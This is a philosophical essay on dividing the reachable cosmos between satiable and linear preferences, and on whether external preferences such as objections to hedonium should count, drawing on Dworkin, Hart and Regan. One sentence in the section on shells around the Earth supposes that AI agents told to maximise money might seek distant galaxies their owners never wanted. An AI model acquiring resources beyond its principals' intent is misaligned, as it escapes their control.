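# What living people may ask about how others use the rest of the cosmos

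## A generous share for everyone, and preferences about the rest

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of them lie outside the Milky Way, and until recently nobody had a practical reason to ask who should get them. Some philosophers now think the question could become urgent. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, write that if artificial intelligence drives explosive industrial growth, people could start settling other star systems within years or decades. They expect that people will capture essentially everything anyone will ever have in the early period of settlement.

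One proposal, the satiable-share compromise, would give every living person a share of the cosmos large enough to satisfy nearly all ordinary wants. The cosmos is so large that these shares together would take up only a tiny fraction of it, and the rest could go to people whose aims have no natural stopping point. This looks like a very good deal for everybody as long as people care mainly about what they receive. But many people also care what others do with their shares, even in galaxies that no one they know will ever visit. How much of the compromise survives depends on whether such concerns should count, and how heavily.

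### How much there is to share

The expansion of space is speeding up, which limits what anyone can reach. Light that leaves Earth today will eventually arrive at some galaxies but never at others. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region within that limit the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. He rounds the number of galaxies up from 17.5 billion because their density is not well known. The estimated total is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe.

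Astronomers put the limit at nearly the same distance. Light from distant galaxies arrives stretched, and the amount of stretching, called redshift, increases with distance. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does. An older paper, *A Map of the Universe*, puts it at 1.69 and estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

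Ships will be slower than light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how many galaxies small self-copying probes could reach if a launcher powered by the Sun fired them off and they then coasted. The probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies (170 billion in the observable universe, compared with Ord's 400 billion) and partly because a coasting probe slows down as space expands. A craft that kept boosting itself back up to half the speed of light would get half as far as light does, so on Ord's figures it could reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies.

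The estimates run from about a hundred million galaxies to twenty billion, but the difference hardly matters to the question of sharing. Even on the lowest estimate, the Milky Way is less than a millionth of one per cent of the total.

Other uncertainties are more fundamental. Ord points out that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. His distances also assume the standard cosmological model, in which constant dark energy keeps the expansion accelerating. Without that acceleration, the limit on what we can reach might not hold. Delay loses little, because only about three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one in five billion of those now reachable. There is therefore time to argue about the division, provided nobody takes everything first.

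Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. Split equally among ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive now, that is 25 stars each. Many stars are dimmer than the Sun, so power is a better measure. Ord puts the galaxy's light output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, or about ten Suns per person. Counting only starlight, each person's share would be over 300 trillion times the roughly 12 trillion watts that all of humanity now controls. Dropping matter into black holes could in principle turn 5.7% of its mass into light, whereas stars radiate less than 0.1% of theirs.

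### Wants that fill up and wants that do not

Whether 25 stars is enough depends on what a person wants them for. A satiable preference is one that a finite amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. For example, a woman might want health, a beautiful house, the company of her friends, a few thousand years of leisure and perhaps a planet to garden. Suppose her satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is x/(x + 0.01), where x is the number of stars she owns. Her satisfaction would be 0.5 with a hundredth of a star, 0.99 with one star and 0.9996 with 25. Dividing Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally among ten billion people would give her two galaxies, but adding these to her 25 stars would raise her satisfaction by at most 0.0004.

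Someone has linear preferences over a resource if they value each further unit as much as the last. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay by the same two writers for the research group Forethought, gives the example of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. A person with linear preferences over galaxies would be indifferent between one galaxy for certain and a coin toss for two. The gardener would think it mad to take that coin toss over a guaranteed 25 stars.

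The standard example of a linear preference is a moral one. Total utilitarians hold that a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, so if one galaxy can support some number of happy lives, two can support twice as many and are twice as good. But linear preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or might collect galaxies as others collect coins, or build ever more shrines to himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will be used to satisfy whichever preferences level off most slowly, and they see no guarantee that those preferences will be admirable.

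Ordinary wants may also be harder to satisfy than the gardener's. Forethought offers a rough check on the very rich. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Steeply diminishing returns to private spending have not so far led them to give most of it away. This is weak evidence, because much of the other 94% is presumably reinvested, which shows little about when anyone's wants run out. The timing of a bargain matters too. People who strike one before they are rich may get nearly everything they want from the first few goods on offer, but people who already have those goods may have only their linear wants left, so the same share could seem small to them.

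### The Milky Way for some, the other galaxies for others

The clearest statement of the compromise comes from the same essay. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that most people hold roughly common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority want a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, living on Earth or elsewhere as they choose. Everyone is wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War is gone, Earth is unspoiled, and there is very little suffering among animals or non-biological beings. Under the compromise, the majority get the Milky Way, and the utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy to fill with as much wellbeing as they can.

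Both sides do very well. A hundred billion people in the Milky Way would have two and a half stars each, far more than the life just described requires. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion and, because their preferences are linear, lose the same fraction of the value they could have had. If they could reach only Armstrong and Sandberg's 116 million galaxies, they would still lose only about one part in 116 million. Splitting the galaxies equally would barely benefit the common-sense group, and the utilitarians would lose half of what they could have had.

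The utilitarians would not be content, as the majority would, with a wonderful Milky Way, because of how much better they may think the future could be. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the step from today's world to a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from that utopia to the best futures humanity could feasibly achieve. Anyone who believes this would see leaving the other galaxies empty as a waste of nearly all the value there is, while most other people would see it as just leaving them alone.

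Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a deal that two groups might reach by trade, even if one were much smaller than the other. The satiable-share compromise turns this idea into a rule for dividing things that nobody yet owns. Everyone alive gets a share that satisfies their satiable preferences, and nearly all the remainder goes to linear ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill endorse the underlying idea, saying that society should aim to satisfy easily satisfied moral views because doing so takes only a small fraction of resources. They are less hopeful about peace among people with different linear aims, who would still have to divide the other galaxies and would see every galaxy a rival won as a loss.

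The example works so smoothly because it leaves out preferences about what others do elsewhere. The common-sense group's utopia is complete once its own galaxy is in order, and nobody in the group minds what happens in Andromeda.

### Minding what others do

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what goods, opportunities or ways of life others have. A man who wants his own Sundays free has a personal preference. If he also wants the shops shut on Sundays in a town he never visits, so that people there won't spend the day shopping, he has an external preference, which more free Sundays for himself would not satisfy.

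Three external preferences put the most strain on the compromise. The one people tend to voice first is disgust at hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. It need not resemble a person, remember anything or know anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe something close to it in their "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. Whether a total utilitarian would build such things depends on her view of wellbeing. If she is a hedonist, and thinks only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters, she may see a galaxy of people with friendships and struggles as a terrible waste of material. Someone who values knowledge, friendship and beauty for their own sake may think a galaxy of hedonium is worth almost nothing. Some people go further and find it repellent, a desecration of a place where something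 better could have existed, and would rather leave the resources unused.

Other people want space to stay wild, or to stay human. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from some environmentalist points of view any wide settlement of other star systems could be a catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. People who want a human cosmos would welcome settlement by recognisable descendants living recognisable lives. Both groups dislike the most likely settlers, because if anyone does fill the far galaxies, the inhabitants probably won't look human. Ord thinks it would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans to make intergalactic journeys that last millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's model probe carries a payload of 30 grams, artificial intelligence included, and they reckon that a ship carrying human couples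 would weigh thousands of tons.

The inhabitants of the rest of the cosmos may well be digital minds, which run on computing hardware and may be conscious or have interests. Storing them would not be a major obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for the connections in a human brain, and at that size a gram of diamond could in theory hold the population of Britain. Some people would forbid making such minds at all, but for different reasons. Some fear for the minds themselves, because an owner could treat them like any other software, switch them off, or design them to enjoy servitude. Others fear for humanity, because digital minds could multiply until they held most of the votes. Strict protections might persuade the first group to accept making digital minds, but might also make matters worse for the second, since protections could include the vote.

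These objections only partly overlap. Hedonium might well run on computers, in which case it would offend people in all three camps. But someone who loathes hedonium may have no objection to digital minds who write novels and fall in love, while a preservationist would object to those minds too.

Giving these people more stars would not make up for what they object to. Suppose the gardener, besides caring about her own life, objects to hedonium, so that a universe full of it subtracts 0.1 from her total. She already has 25 stars, and any number of extra stars can add at most 0.0004, so the loss is 250 times larger. Her own stars stay free of hedonium, but even multiplying her share by a million would leave the universe outside it much as before. The only share big enough to help would leave no room for anybody else's plans. The same is true if she objects to the loss of wild galaxies or the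 existence of digital minds, because those objections also concern what lies outside her share.

She might instead use a vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, a majority could ban goods or activities that it does not especially value but a minority values highly. In the Milky Way example, the common-sense majority could give up almost nothing by imposing such a ban, and the utilitarians would lose nearly everything they hoped for. Whether that would be an abuse of power or a proper use of it depends on how much weight external preferences deserve.

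People defend four main views about such preferences. Some would ignore them when deciding who gets what, as Dworkin argued we should. Others would let people trade over them, so that a person who dreads hedonium could offer its would-be makers something in return for making less of it. A third group would let the living set limits on what anyone may do with distant space. In the strongest version, each person could veto uses of resources they don't own. A fourth group would put the future inhabitants of distant galaxies first, on the ground that they will have far more at stake there than anyone now on Earth.

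## When preferences about others' resources break the compromise

Some objections to what happens in distant galaxies would cost almost nothing to honour, and others would cost everything. A small model helps to tell them apart. Take the gardener again, and write her satisfaction as

S = x/(x + 0.01) − D(f)

where x is the number of stars she owns and f is the fraction of everyone else's resources that goes to uses she dislikes. With her 25 stars, the first term is 0.9996. D is the harm that other people's choices do her, by her own lights. For now it never goes above 0.1.

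Suppose a billion galaxies lie outside the Milky Way, a round number within the range of estimates. One person, the builder, has linear preferences. He wants to fill all these galaxies with hedonium, and his satisfaction is the fraction he fills, so each galaxy he leaves alone lowers his satisfaction by a billionth. The number he must leave alone to reduce her harm to zero depends on the shape of D.

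| What the gardener wants | Harm D | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy of some kind to exist | 0.1 if there is none, otherwise 0 | One billionth |
| No hedonium nearby | 0.1 × the fraction of the nearest hundred galaxies that is hedonium | One ten-millionth |
| At least half of space kept as she likes | 0 while f is at most ½, 0.1 above that | Half |
| As little hedonium as possible, each galaxy being as bad as the last | 0.1 × f | Everything, with no cheap stopping point on the way |
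| No hedonium anywhere | 0 if f = 0, otherwise 0.1 | Everything |

### What each objection costs

A wish for one galaxy is easy to grant. The gardener may want a wild galaxy to exist somewhere, or one where people live much as they do now, and the builder can leave one galaxy out of his plans. The bigger the cosmos, the less he minds doing so.

An objection only to what happens nearby is about as easy to accommodate, provided "nearby" has an edge. If the objection merely fades with distance, the number of galaxies the builder must clear depends on how fast it fades, because there is so much more space far away than close by. It isn't enough to know that the gardener minds distant galaxies less. Suppose galaxies are spread evenly through space, and choose a unit of length such that a sphere one unit in radius holds one galaxy. A billion galaxies then fill a sphere 1,000 units in radius, and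 the number at distance r grows as r². If a galaxy twice as far away bothers the gardener a quarter as much, the two effects cancel, and every layer of equal thickness does her the same harm. To halve that harm, the builder must clear the inner half of the radius, which holds an eighth of the galaxies. To cut it by 90%, he must clear 73% of them. But if a galaxy twice as far away bothers her only a sixteenth as much, clearing the nearest thousandth of the galaxies removes 99% of the harm.

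A person who wants half of space left wild is asking for a proportion, so the builder loses half of the galaxies whether there are one billion or twenty billion. If she would settle for 1%, he would lose only 1%, which is tolerable. He might accept a half share if he had to, but with linear preferences he will refuse if he thinks he has better than even odds of getting his way in a vote or a fight.

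When every galaxy of hedonium is as bad as the last, there is no natural point at which to compromise. Each 1% of the galaxies that the builder concedes removes 1% of the harm to the gardener and 1% of the value to the builder. The satiable-share compromise works because some galaxies are worth a lot to one side and almost nothing to the other, and here none are. Maximizing everyone's total satisfaction doesn't produce a compromise either. If each galaxy of hedonium harms the objectors more than it benefits the builders, the total is highest with no hedonium, and if it harms them less, the total is highest with hedonium everywhere.

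This kind of conflict can arise without disgust. A contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if nothing in it were offensive. Others hope for a "worthy successor" that differs radically from us. Someone who wants as many human galaxies as possible loses one whenever a galaxy goes to the successors, just as in the gardener's case. If a thousand would satisfy her, the dispute nearly disappears.

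Two such rivals could still do better by compromising than by fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes the general case that groups with different values can expect to gain by settling instead of fighting for everything. If each side has an even chance of winning, and the fight would wreck a tenth of the galaxies, each can expect 45% of them from fighting, so each should prefer an even split. But together they gain only the tenth that fighting would have wrecked, whereas in the Milky Way arrangement each side got nearly everything it wanted.

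They might also find a use of resources that both like. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create a society of beings with plenty of both. That might satisfy a gardener who objects to hedonium because it lacks knowledge. This approach is less promising when both sides are linear, because each side's best use of a galaxy is probably very specific, and a hybrid would fall well short of both.

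### Why a total ban is hard to buy off

If the gardener finds even one galaxy of hedonium intolerable, keeping the other 999,999,999 free of it does him no good. How much the builder loses from a total ban depends on his next-best plan. If he thinks blissful creatures who also write music are 90% as valuable per star as hedonium, he loses 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect a bigger loss. They think the value of different uses of the same resources is probably distributed like wealth and city sizes, with a very few uses far more valuable than nearly all the rest. Banning the best use could then destroy most of the value that someone with a linear view hoped for.

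Ordinary psychology can produce something close to a total ban without being fanatical. The compromise relies on the gardener's enjoyment levelling off as she gets more stars. Suppose her horror at hedonium levels off in the same way, so that D = 0.1 × n/(n + 0.01), where n is the number of hedonium galaxies. A single galaxy then does 99% of the harm that a billion would, so she would hardly feel better if the builder gave up all his galaxies but one. The same insensitivity to scale that lets people satisfy their own wants with few resources can mean that others must give up a great deal to satisfy their objections.

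Moorhouse and MacAskill run into the same difficulty with moral theories that cap value. Such a theory might cap the total of good things and the total of bad things separately, weigh them equally, and count a common-sense utopia around one star as more than halfway to the cap. If a civilisation filled all 10²² stars within reach and got everything right except for one star's worth of bad things, that one star would keep the whole future below half of its possible value.

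Once one galaxy of hedonium exists, more of it makes almost no difference to someone who objects to its existing anywhere, so the builder may as well carry on. Such a galaxy may already exist. If the universe is as large as leading theories suggest, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that a vast number of alien civilisations exist elsewhere, and some of them may like hedonium. A ban here might therefore gain the objector nothing. Demanding one makes more sense if she objects to what we do, or to what happens in the part of the universe we can affect.

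Even then, no division of territory will satisfy her. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people start communities under whatever rules their members accept. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought it could accommodate almost all visions of utopia, except those based on force and domination. Her demand for a cosmos without hedonium seems to be one of the exceptions, since it would bind people who want to build hedonium and never agreed to the ban. She could reply that nobody should be free to start a community of slaveholders either, but slavery wrongs the slaves, and it is harder to identify anyone who would be wronged by a galaxy of hedonium.

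The strength of people's objections matters as well as their shape. If D is capped at 0.1, a universe full of hedonium still leaves the gardener at 0.8996, which is a very good life by her own standards. If the cap is 2 and the harm is still linear, her satisfaction falls to zero when about half the galaxies are hedonium. Past that point, she would rather own nothing in a universe without hedonium than keep her 25 stars, so a generous share gives her no reason to accept the deal.

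### When many people object

The compromise has to satisfy everyone alive, but meeting ten billion objections need not take ten billion times as much space as meeting one. A single wild galaxy pleases everyone who wants a wild galaxy to exist. If three groups each demand half of space, one to keep it wild, one to keep it free of hedonium and one to keep it free of digital minds, then the same wild half satisfies all three. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want to exist for moral reasons. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it benefits, whoever provided it. Forethought worries that coalitions might use this to keep large parts of space as nature preserves, which it counts as having no value.

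Compatible demands require only as many resources as the largest of them, while incompatible demands add up. If one group wants half of space left wild and another wants half of it filled with human settlements, together they claim all of it and leave nothing for the builder. Ten billion people who each want just one galaxy, all of different kinds, would need ten times as many galaxies as the model contains, but if their wishes fall into only a million kinds, a thousandth of the model's galaxies is enough.

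Bans combine differently because they rule out uses everywhere instead of reserving places. Suppose one ban rules out half of the things anyone could do with a galaxy. A second ban also rules out half, and the two are independent, meaning that a use allowed by the first is no more or less likely than any other to be allowed by the second. Together they leave a quarter of the possible uses. Ten such bans leave 1/1024, and twenty leave less than a millionth. Milder bans have the same effect in larger numbers. A hundred independent bans that each rule out only 5% leave 0.6%, even though each group's ban alone would leave people free to do nearly anything.

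The builder can still do well with a short list, because he needs only one use that he likes. Suppose he ranks all the uses, each is worth 1% less to him than the one above, and the bans are unrelated to his ranking. After ten independent bans, his best remaining option is worth on average 9% as much as his favourite. If each use is worth only 0.01% less than the one above, the average is 91%. So the damage depends on how particular he is, and someone with linear views is probably very particular.

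Moorhouse and MacAskill use similar arithmetic to explain why a single flaw can spoil an otherwise wonderful future. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. With ten factors, the average is again 1/1024.

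Real bans would not be independent, because people tend to forbid what strikes them as unnatural, and one strange practice can offend many groups at once. Ten real bans would probably overlap and leave far more than 1/1024 of the list. But the uses that everybody bans may be the ones that linear users most want. Moorhouse and MacAskill list this danger among the ways to lose most of the future's value. They suggest that a broadly liberal society might ban the best things because they seemed unnatural or a threat to order, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs.

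### Shells around the Earth

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, describes a cosmos divided into shells around the Earth to avoid these collisions. The innermost shell is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming, where people still have ordinary jobs and go to parties at the weekend. Successive shells further out hold people who live for centuries, people who redesign their bodies, and people who live in simulations. Beyond them are minds that are not human in any meaningful sense, and then beings whose welfare has been optimised, perhaps vast numbers of tiny minds in constant euphoria. The outermost shell holds matter arranged to serve our idealised values, whatever they turn out to be, possibly with nobody there to experience anything.

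The compromise relies on what the author calls a happy coincidence. "Mundane" values, such as wanting to raise children or be admired by friends, can be fully satisfied with limited resources and concern things close to us in space and time. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are linear in resources and apply equally at any place or time. Distant resources can therefore be used for exotic values without taking away the nearby ones that mundane values depend on.

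A footnote gives a numerical example in which the mundane side assigns 100 points to all the near resources and 1 point to all the distant ones, and the exotic side does the reverse. If they split everything evenly, each gets 50.5 points. If each takes what it prefers, both get 100. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this second division: Nash's, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which equalises their proportional gains.

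The result depends heavily on the mundane side assigning only 1 point to the distant galaxies. Suppose it also cares about keeping the exotic side from using them, and assigns them 50 points instead. An even split then gives it 75 points, and the exchange raises that only to 100 out of a possible 150. If it assigns 100 points to the distant galaxies, it gains nothing from the exchange, and if it assigns more, the exchange makes it worse off.

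The author roughly estimates the chance of the happy outcome at about 5%, by multiplying four probabilities: 75% that resources go to whichever values place the most weight on them, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the resources are divided, 45% that they still favor different resources at that point, and 30% that the division then lasts. The author calls the multiplication naive and says that further thought could easily shift the numbers. The total would rise to only 11% if the two kinds of value were certain to favor different resources, and to 17% if the division were certain to last.

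The 45% reflects considerations on both sides. Some attachments are to a particular place, so a believer who reveres Jerusalem or the Ganges has no use for a copy in another galaxy. The division might also happen early, before ordinary wants have grown. On the other hand, people might tell AI systems to make them as much money as possible, and so create agents that seek distant galaxies their owners never wanted. People who compete for status may want whatever their neighbours have. Conversations with superintelligent advisers could also change what people care about.

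The author also reports that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties feels no excitement when they imagine that the universe is ten times larger than we thought. The author admits that such feelings may be unreliable when the subject is so remote. Such feelings are also evidence only about personal preferences. Someone could be indifferent to the size of the universe and still be appalled to learn that it contained ten times as much hedonium.

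A commenter on the essay argued that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative", meaning that each person would think the other's worse than nothing. In the model, both people would have a D above 1. The commenter's example is one person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who thinks life in an environment wholly managed by AI would be torture for everyone in it. The commenter says these two can't compromise.

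The author replied that the essay makes a claim about the values people actually hold, and that values like these are rare. People who see nature as full of suffering usually care about total suffering, wherever and whenever it occurs, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth. The author admitted to having no good answer for someone who would find any suffering on Earth intolerable, but doubted that many such people exist. Contested holy places seemed a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, others would mourn the loss of the mosque that stands in the way, and extra galaxies can't satisfy both groups because they want the same site. The commenter was not persuaded, and answered that some people want to abolish wild nature and others think it sacred, so somebody will lose out.

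In the reply's favor, moving the dispute from Earth to distant space could turn the two opponents into allies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some people focused on suffering would oppose settling other star systems, as would some environmentalists. If distant galaxies are lifeless, leaving them alone suits both the person who loves wilderness and the person who dreads suffering, so one reserve can serve them both. But this does nothing for the builder, who now faces two groups that oppose settlement.

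The author also proposes a test for the best future: nobody who imagines it should mourn the loss of anything. People who want one wild galaxy, or a neighbourhood free of hedonium, could find nothing to mourn in the outer shells. People who want half of space would have something to mourn unless the builders gave up half of what they hoped for. That strains the compromise badly, though the loss is at least a definite amount. The compromise breaks for people who mind every galaxy equally, or can't tolerate even one, because either they or the builders will mourn however the shells are drawn. Forethought shares the author's hope that such conflicts are unusual, and expects that most people's values are not directly opposed. That is a claim about what people want, and neither the author nor the commenter has yet offered data on it.

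## The case for leaving external preferences out of the count

Ronald Dworkin thought that a government deciding who gets what should give no weight to people's wishes about what others have. On this view, it would not matter how many people object to hedonium, or how strongly. In the model, this means deleting D, so that when space is divided, nothing the builder does in other galaxies can count as lowering the gardener's satisfaction.

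If he was right, ordinary people's horror is a much smaller threat to the compromise than it appeared from the arithmetic. But the argument changed a good deal in response to criticism, and it has a consequence the builder would not like.

### The law school

Dworkin first made the argument in two essays, "Reverse Discrimination" and "What Rights Do We Have?", both in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). His main example is a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support the rule because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference. He might also support it because he despises black people and dislikes seeing the races mix, which is an external preference.

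Dworkin was arguing with utilitarians who justify a policy by showing that it satisfies more preferences than it frustrates. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, his reasoning starts from the principle that a government owes all its citizens equal concern and respect. Adding up preferences seems to honor that principle, because it gives everyone's wishes the same weight. But if wishes about other people count too, a black applicant's chances depend not only on how many others want the place for themselves, but also on how much people who have no use for it like him or approve of the way he lives. If their contempt for him decides the outcome, the government has not treated him as an equal. Dworkin concluded that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences.

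Voting can't exclude external preferences, because a ballot doesn't show why someone cast it. So in "What Rights Do We Have?" Dworkin used rights as a practical substitute. He argued that if external preferences would probably tip a vote against some liberty, people should have a right to that liberty whatever the majority wants.

Without a filter, the wishes of enough bigots could outweigh the losses of their victims, even if each victim loses more than any one bigot gains. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they disliked merely knowing a small minority lived among them, and warned that a utilitarian might end up in favour of removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian himself, replied that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering of the Jews. Chang answers that the example doesn't depend on intensity, since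 one can always add more Nazis. Giving their wishes less weight wouldn't help either, because it only raises the number of Nazis required.

The builder can lose by the same arithmetic. His satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a universe of hedonium lowers each gardener's by 0.1, so eleven gardeners outweigh him. If officials counted the gardeners' objections at a hundredth of their full weight, it would take 1,001. With billions of people alive, a large enough crowd of mildly offended people could still outweigh him under any discount short of complete exclusion.

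### Hart's reply, and Regan's

Dworkin called the inclusion of external preferences "a form of double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied this in a 1979 essay, reprinted in Nino's anthology *Rights*. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and a low-caste neighbour one. In Dworkin's own example, some people want a swimming pool for their own use and non-swimmers also support it, but each non-swimmer has one preference, which is counted once. Hart argued that officials who ignored it would be undercounting, which seems just as bad a failure to treat people as equals. He thought that heterosexual liberals, who had nothing to gain personally, might well have decided the outcome when England legalised homosexual relationships in 1967. It is hard to see how the losing side could complain that the procedure had treated them unequally.

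A hostile external preference doesn't add a second supporter to anyone's wish, so the charge of double counting doesn't apply to it. Hart thought Dworkin's real objection in such cases was to the preference's content, its denial of liberty or respect, rather than to its being about other people. Hart also did not accept that losing a vote means being despised. The majority may just be telling the minority, as the gardener could tell the builder, that too few people share their view and that they should persuade more.

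Hart also noticed that on this argument people have a right to a liberty only where prejudice threatens it, so their rights would disappear as their society became more tolerant. The builder would have a right to make hedonium only for as long as enough people loathed it. Hart preferred to protect liberties more directly, because some, such as worship, speech and sexual relationships, matter too much in a human life to depend on how many people favour or oppose them. Filling distant galaxies is hard to include among these. Being forbidden to convert his six-hundred-millionth galaxy would not change the builder's daily life the way being forbidden to practise a religion changes a believer's. The builder could reply that he cares about this more than anything else, but the gardener can say the same about her objection.

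In *Glosses on Dworkin* (1978), the law professor Donald Regan complained that the filter would catch far too much. Dworkin had defended minimum-wage laws by arguing that external preferences were unlikely to have produced them. Regan thought that in a large and varied democracy almost every law passes because of such preferences. People who will never earn the minimum wage vote for it because they think it makes the distribution of income fairer. Dworkin had written, in an appendix to his book, that people "will vote their external preferences", and asked how else they should choose their legislators. Regan could not see how to reconcile this with the defence of the minimum wage. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely later attacked the distinction between external and personal preferences in the November 1983 issue of the Duke Law Journal.

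Part of the trouble goes away if one asks what could justify a law rather than why people voted for it. A ban on torturing digital minds would have to come, at least at first, from human voters, most of whom would never meet such a mind. The minds' own interest in not suffering would justify the ban, without any need to count the voters' feelings. Low-paid workers' interests can justify a minimum wage in the same way. A ban on hedonium is harder to defend this way, because its supporters would have to identify someone whose own life the ban improves.

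Dworkin replied to Hart that he had used the phrase about double counting only to summarise his argument. He then restated the argument without the phrase.

### Sarah and her admirers

Dworkin begins *Is There a Right to Pornography?* with the old liberal problem of how far people should have a right to do the wrong thing. In the version reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (1985) as "Do We Have a Right to Pornography?", he imagines a constitution that requires officials to count the preferences of a woman called Sarah twice and everyone else's once. Nobody would think it treated people as equals. He then supposes that the constitution is neutral, but that a surprising number of people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials count what these admirers want, Sarah may do as well as she would have under the unequal constitution.

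Suppose the town can build either a studio for Sarah, worth 5 to her, or a workshop for Tom, worth 8 to him. If officials count everyone's personal preferences once, Tom wins 8 to 5. If they count Sarah's twice, she wins 10 to 8. Now suppose they count hers once but add the wishes of twenty admirers, who would each gain 0.25 from seeing her treated as if she counted double. Her total is 5 + 20 × 0.25 = 10, so she again wins 10 to 8, the same result as under the double counting that the constitution was supposed to exclude.

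If Sarah had only five admirers, she would have 6.25 and Tom would still get his workshop, so counting the admirers' preferences need not change the result. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, published in *Utilitas* in 1994, treats the effect on the outcome as a separate question. Its complaint is that a utilitarian who gives Sarah's preference double value is morally inconsistent, whatever the town builds.

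Counting the admirers' preference is inconsistent because, unlike Tom, who wants a workshop, they want a different rule for weighing people's wishes, and a utilitarian already has a rule. Dworkin gave the starker example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer. He argued that this preference competes with utilitarian theory for the same "logical space". Anyone who believes in weighing all preferences equally must believe that the Nazi's theory is false, and so can't treat it as one more taste to satisfy.

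Chang doubts that there is a contradiction here. A utilitarian can think a rival theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still believe he ought to satisfy those who go on holding it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* adds that if officials counted the Nazi's preference and it prevailed, they would be justifying the result on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim to have the true theory of justice. Chang worries more about how such a utilitarian would behave. He would become partly a pollster, making some people's lives worse to satisfy others' belief in a theory he considered baseless, merely because it was popular. This seems to me a better reason for the filter than the charge of inconsistency, since it doesn't depend on what counts as a contradiction.

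Some people who object to how others use distant space closely resemble Sarah's admirers. Someone who wants the interests of digital minds to count for nothing, for example, is asking to change how interests are weighed. The gardener isn't asking for that. She needn't think the builder's wishes deserve less weight than hers, and she would be glad to see him succeed if he wanted to fill his galaxies with orchards. Even if we should exclude preferences about whose wishes matter, we need a further argument to exclude preferences about what the universe contains.

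### Wild galaxies and the snail darter

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) divides preferences more finely, into three kinds. Political preferences are about how the community's goods, resources and opportunities should be distributed to other people. They include both formal theories of justice and the wish that people one likes should have more. Impersonal preferences are about things other than anybody's life or situation, such as the progress of science or the survival of beautiful things one will never see. Personal preferences are about one's own experiences or situation. Dworkin allows that these kinds may overlap and that some preferences may fit none of them.

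The wish for wild galaxies looks impersonal, since an empty galaxy has no inhabitants who could be affected. The demand that digital minds get nothing is political. So is much of the wish for a human cosmos, because someone who wants the galaxies to go to our descendants and not to machines favours some possible owners over others. But a person who mainly wants somebody to go on writing string quartets, and doesn't mind who, has an impersonal preference.

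Hedonium is the hardest case to classify. If the gardener would mind it just as much had it formed naturally, her preference seems impersonal. If she is outraged that a government would grant anyone galaxies for such a purpose, her preference is political. If hedonium consists of subjects who have lives, however simple, a wish that none of it exist is partly about those subjects.

Dworkin introduced these categories to ask whether a society that wants its members to be equally well off should compensate them for disappointed preferences. He thought it should not do so for political preferences, because otherwise a bigot could claim extra money for having to see black people own as much as white people. So could believers in aristocracy or merit, and even egalitarians with the wrong theory of equality. In his view, a good society treats its principle of equality as something everyone should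 accept because it is right, and doesn't compensate people for rejecting it.

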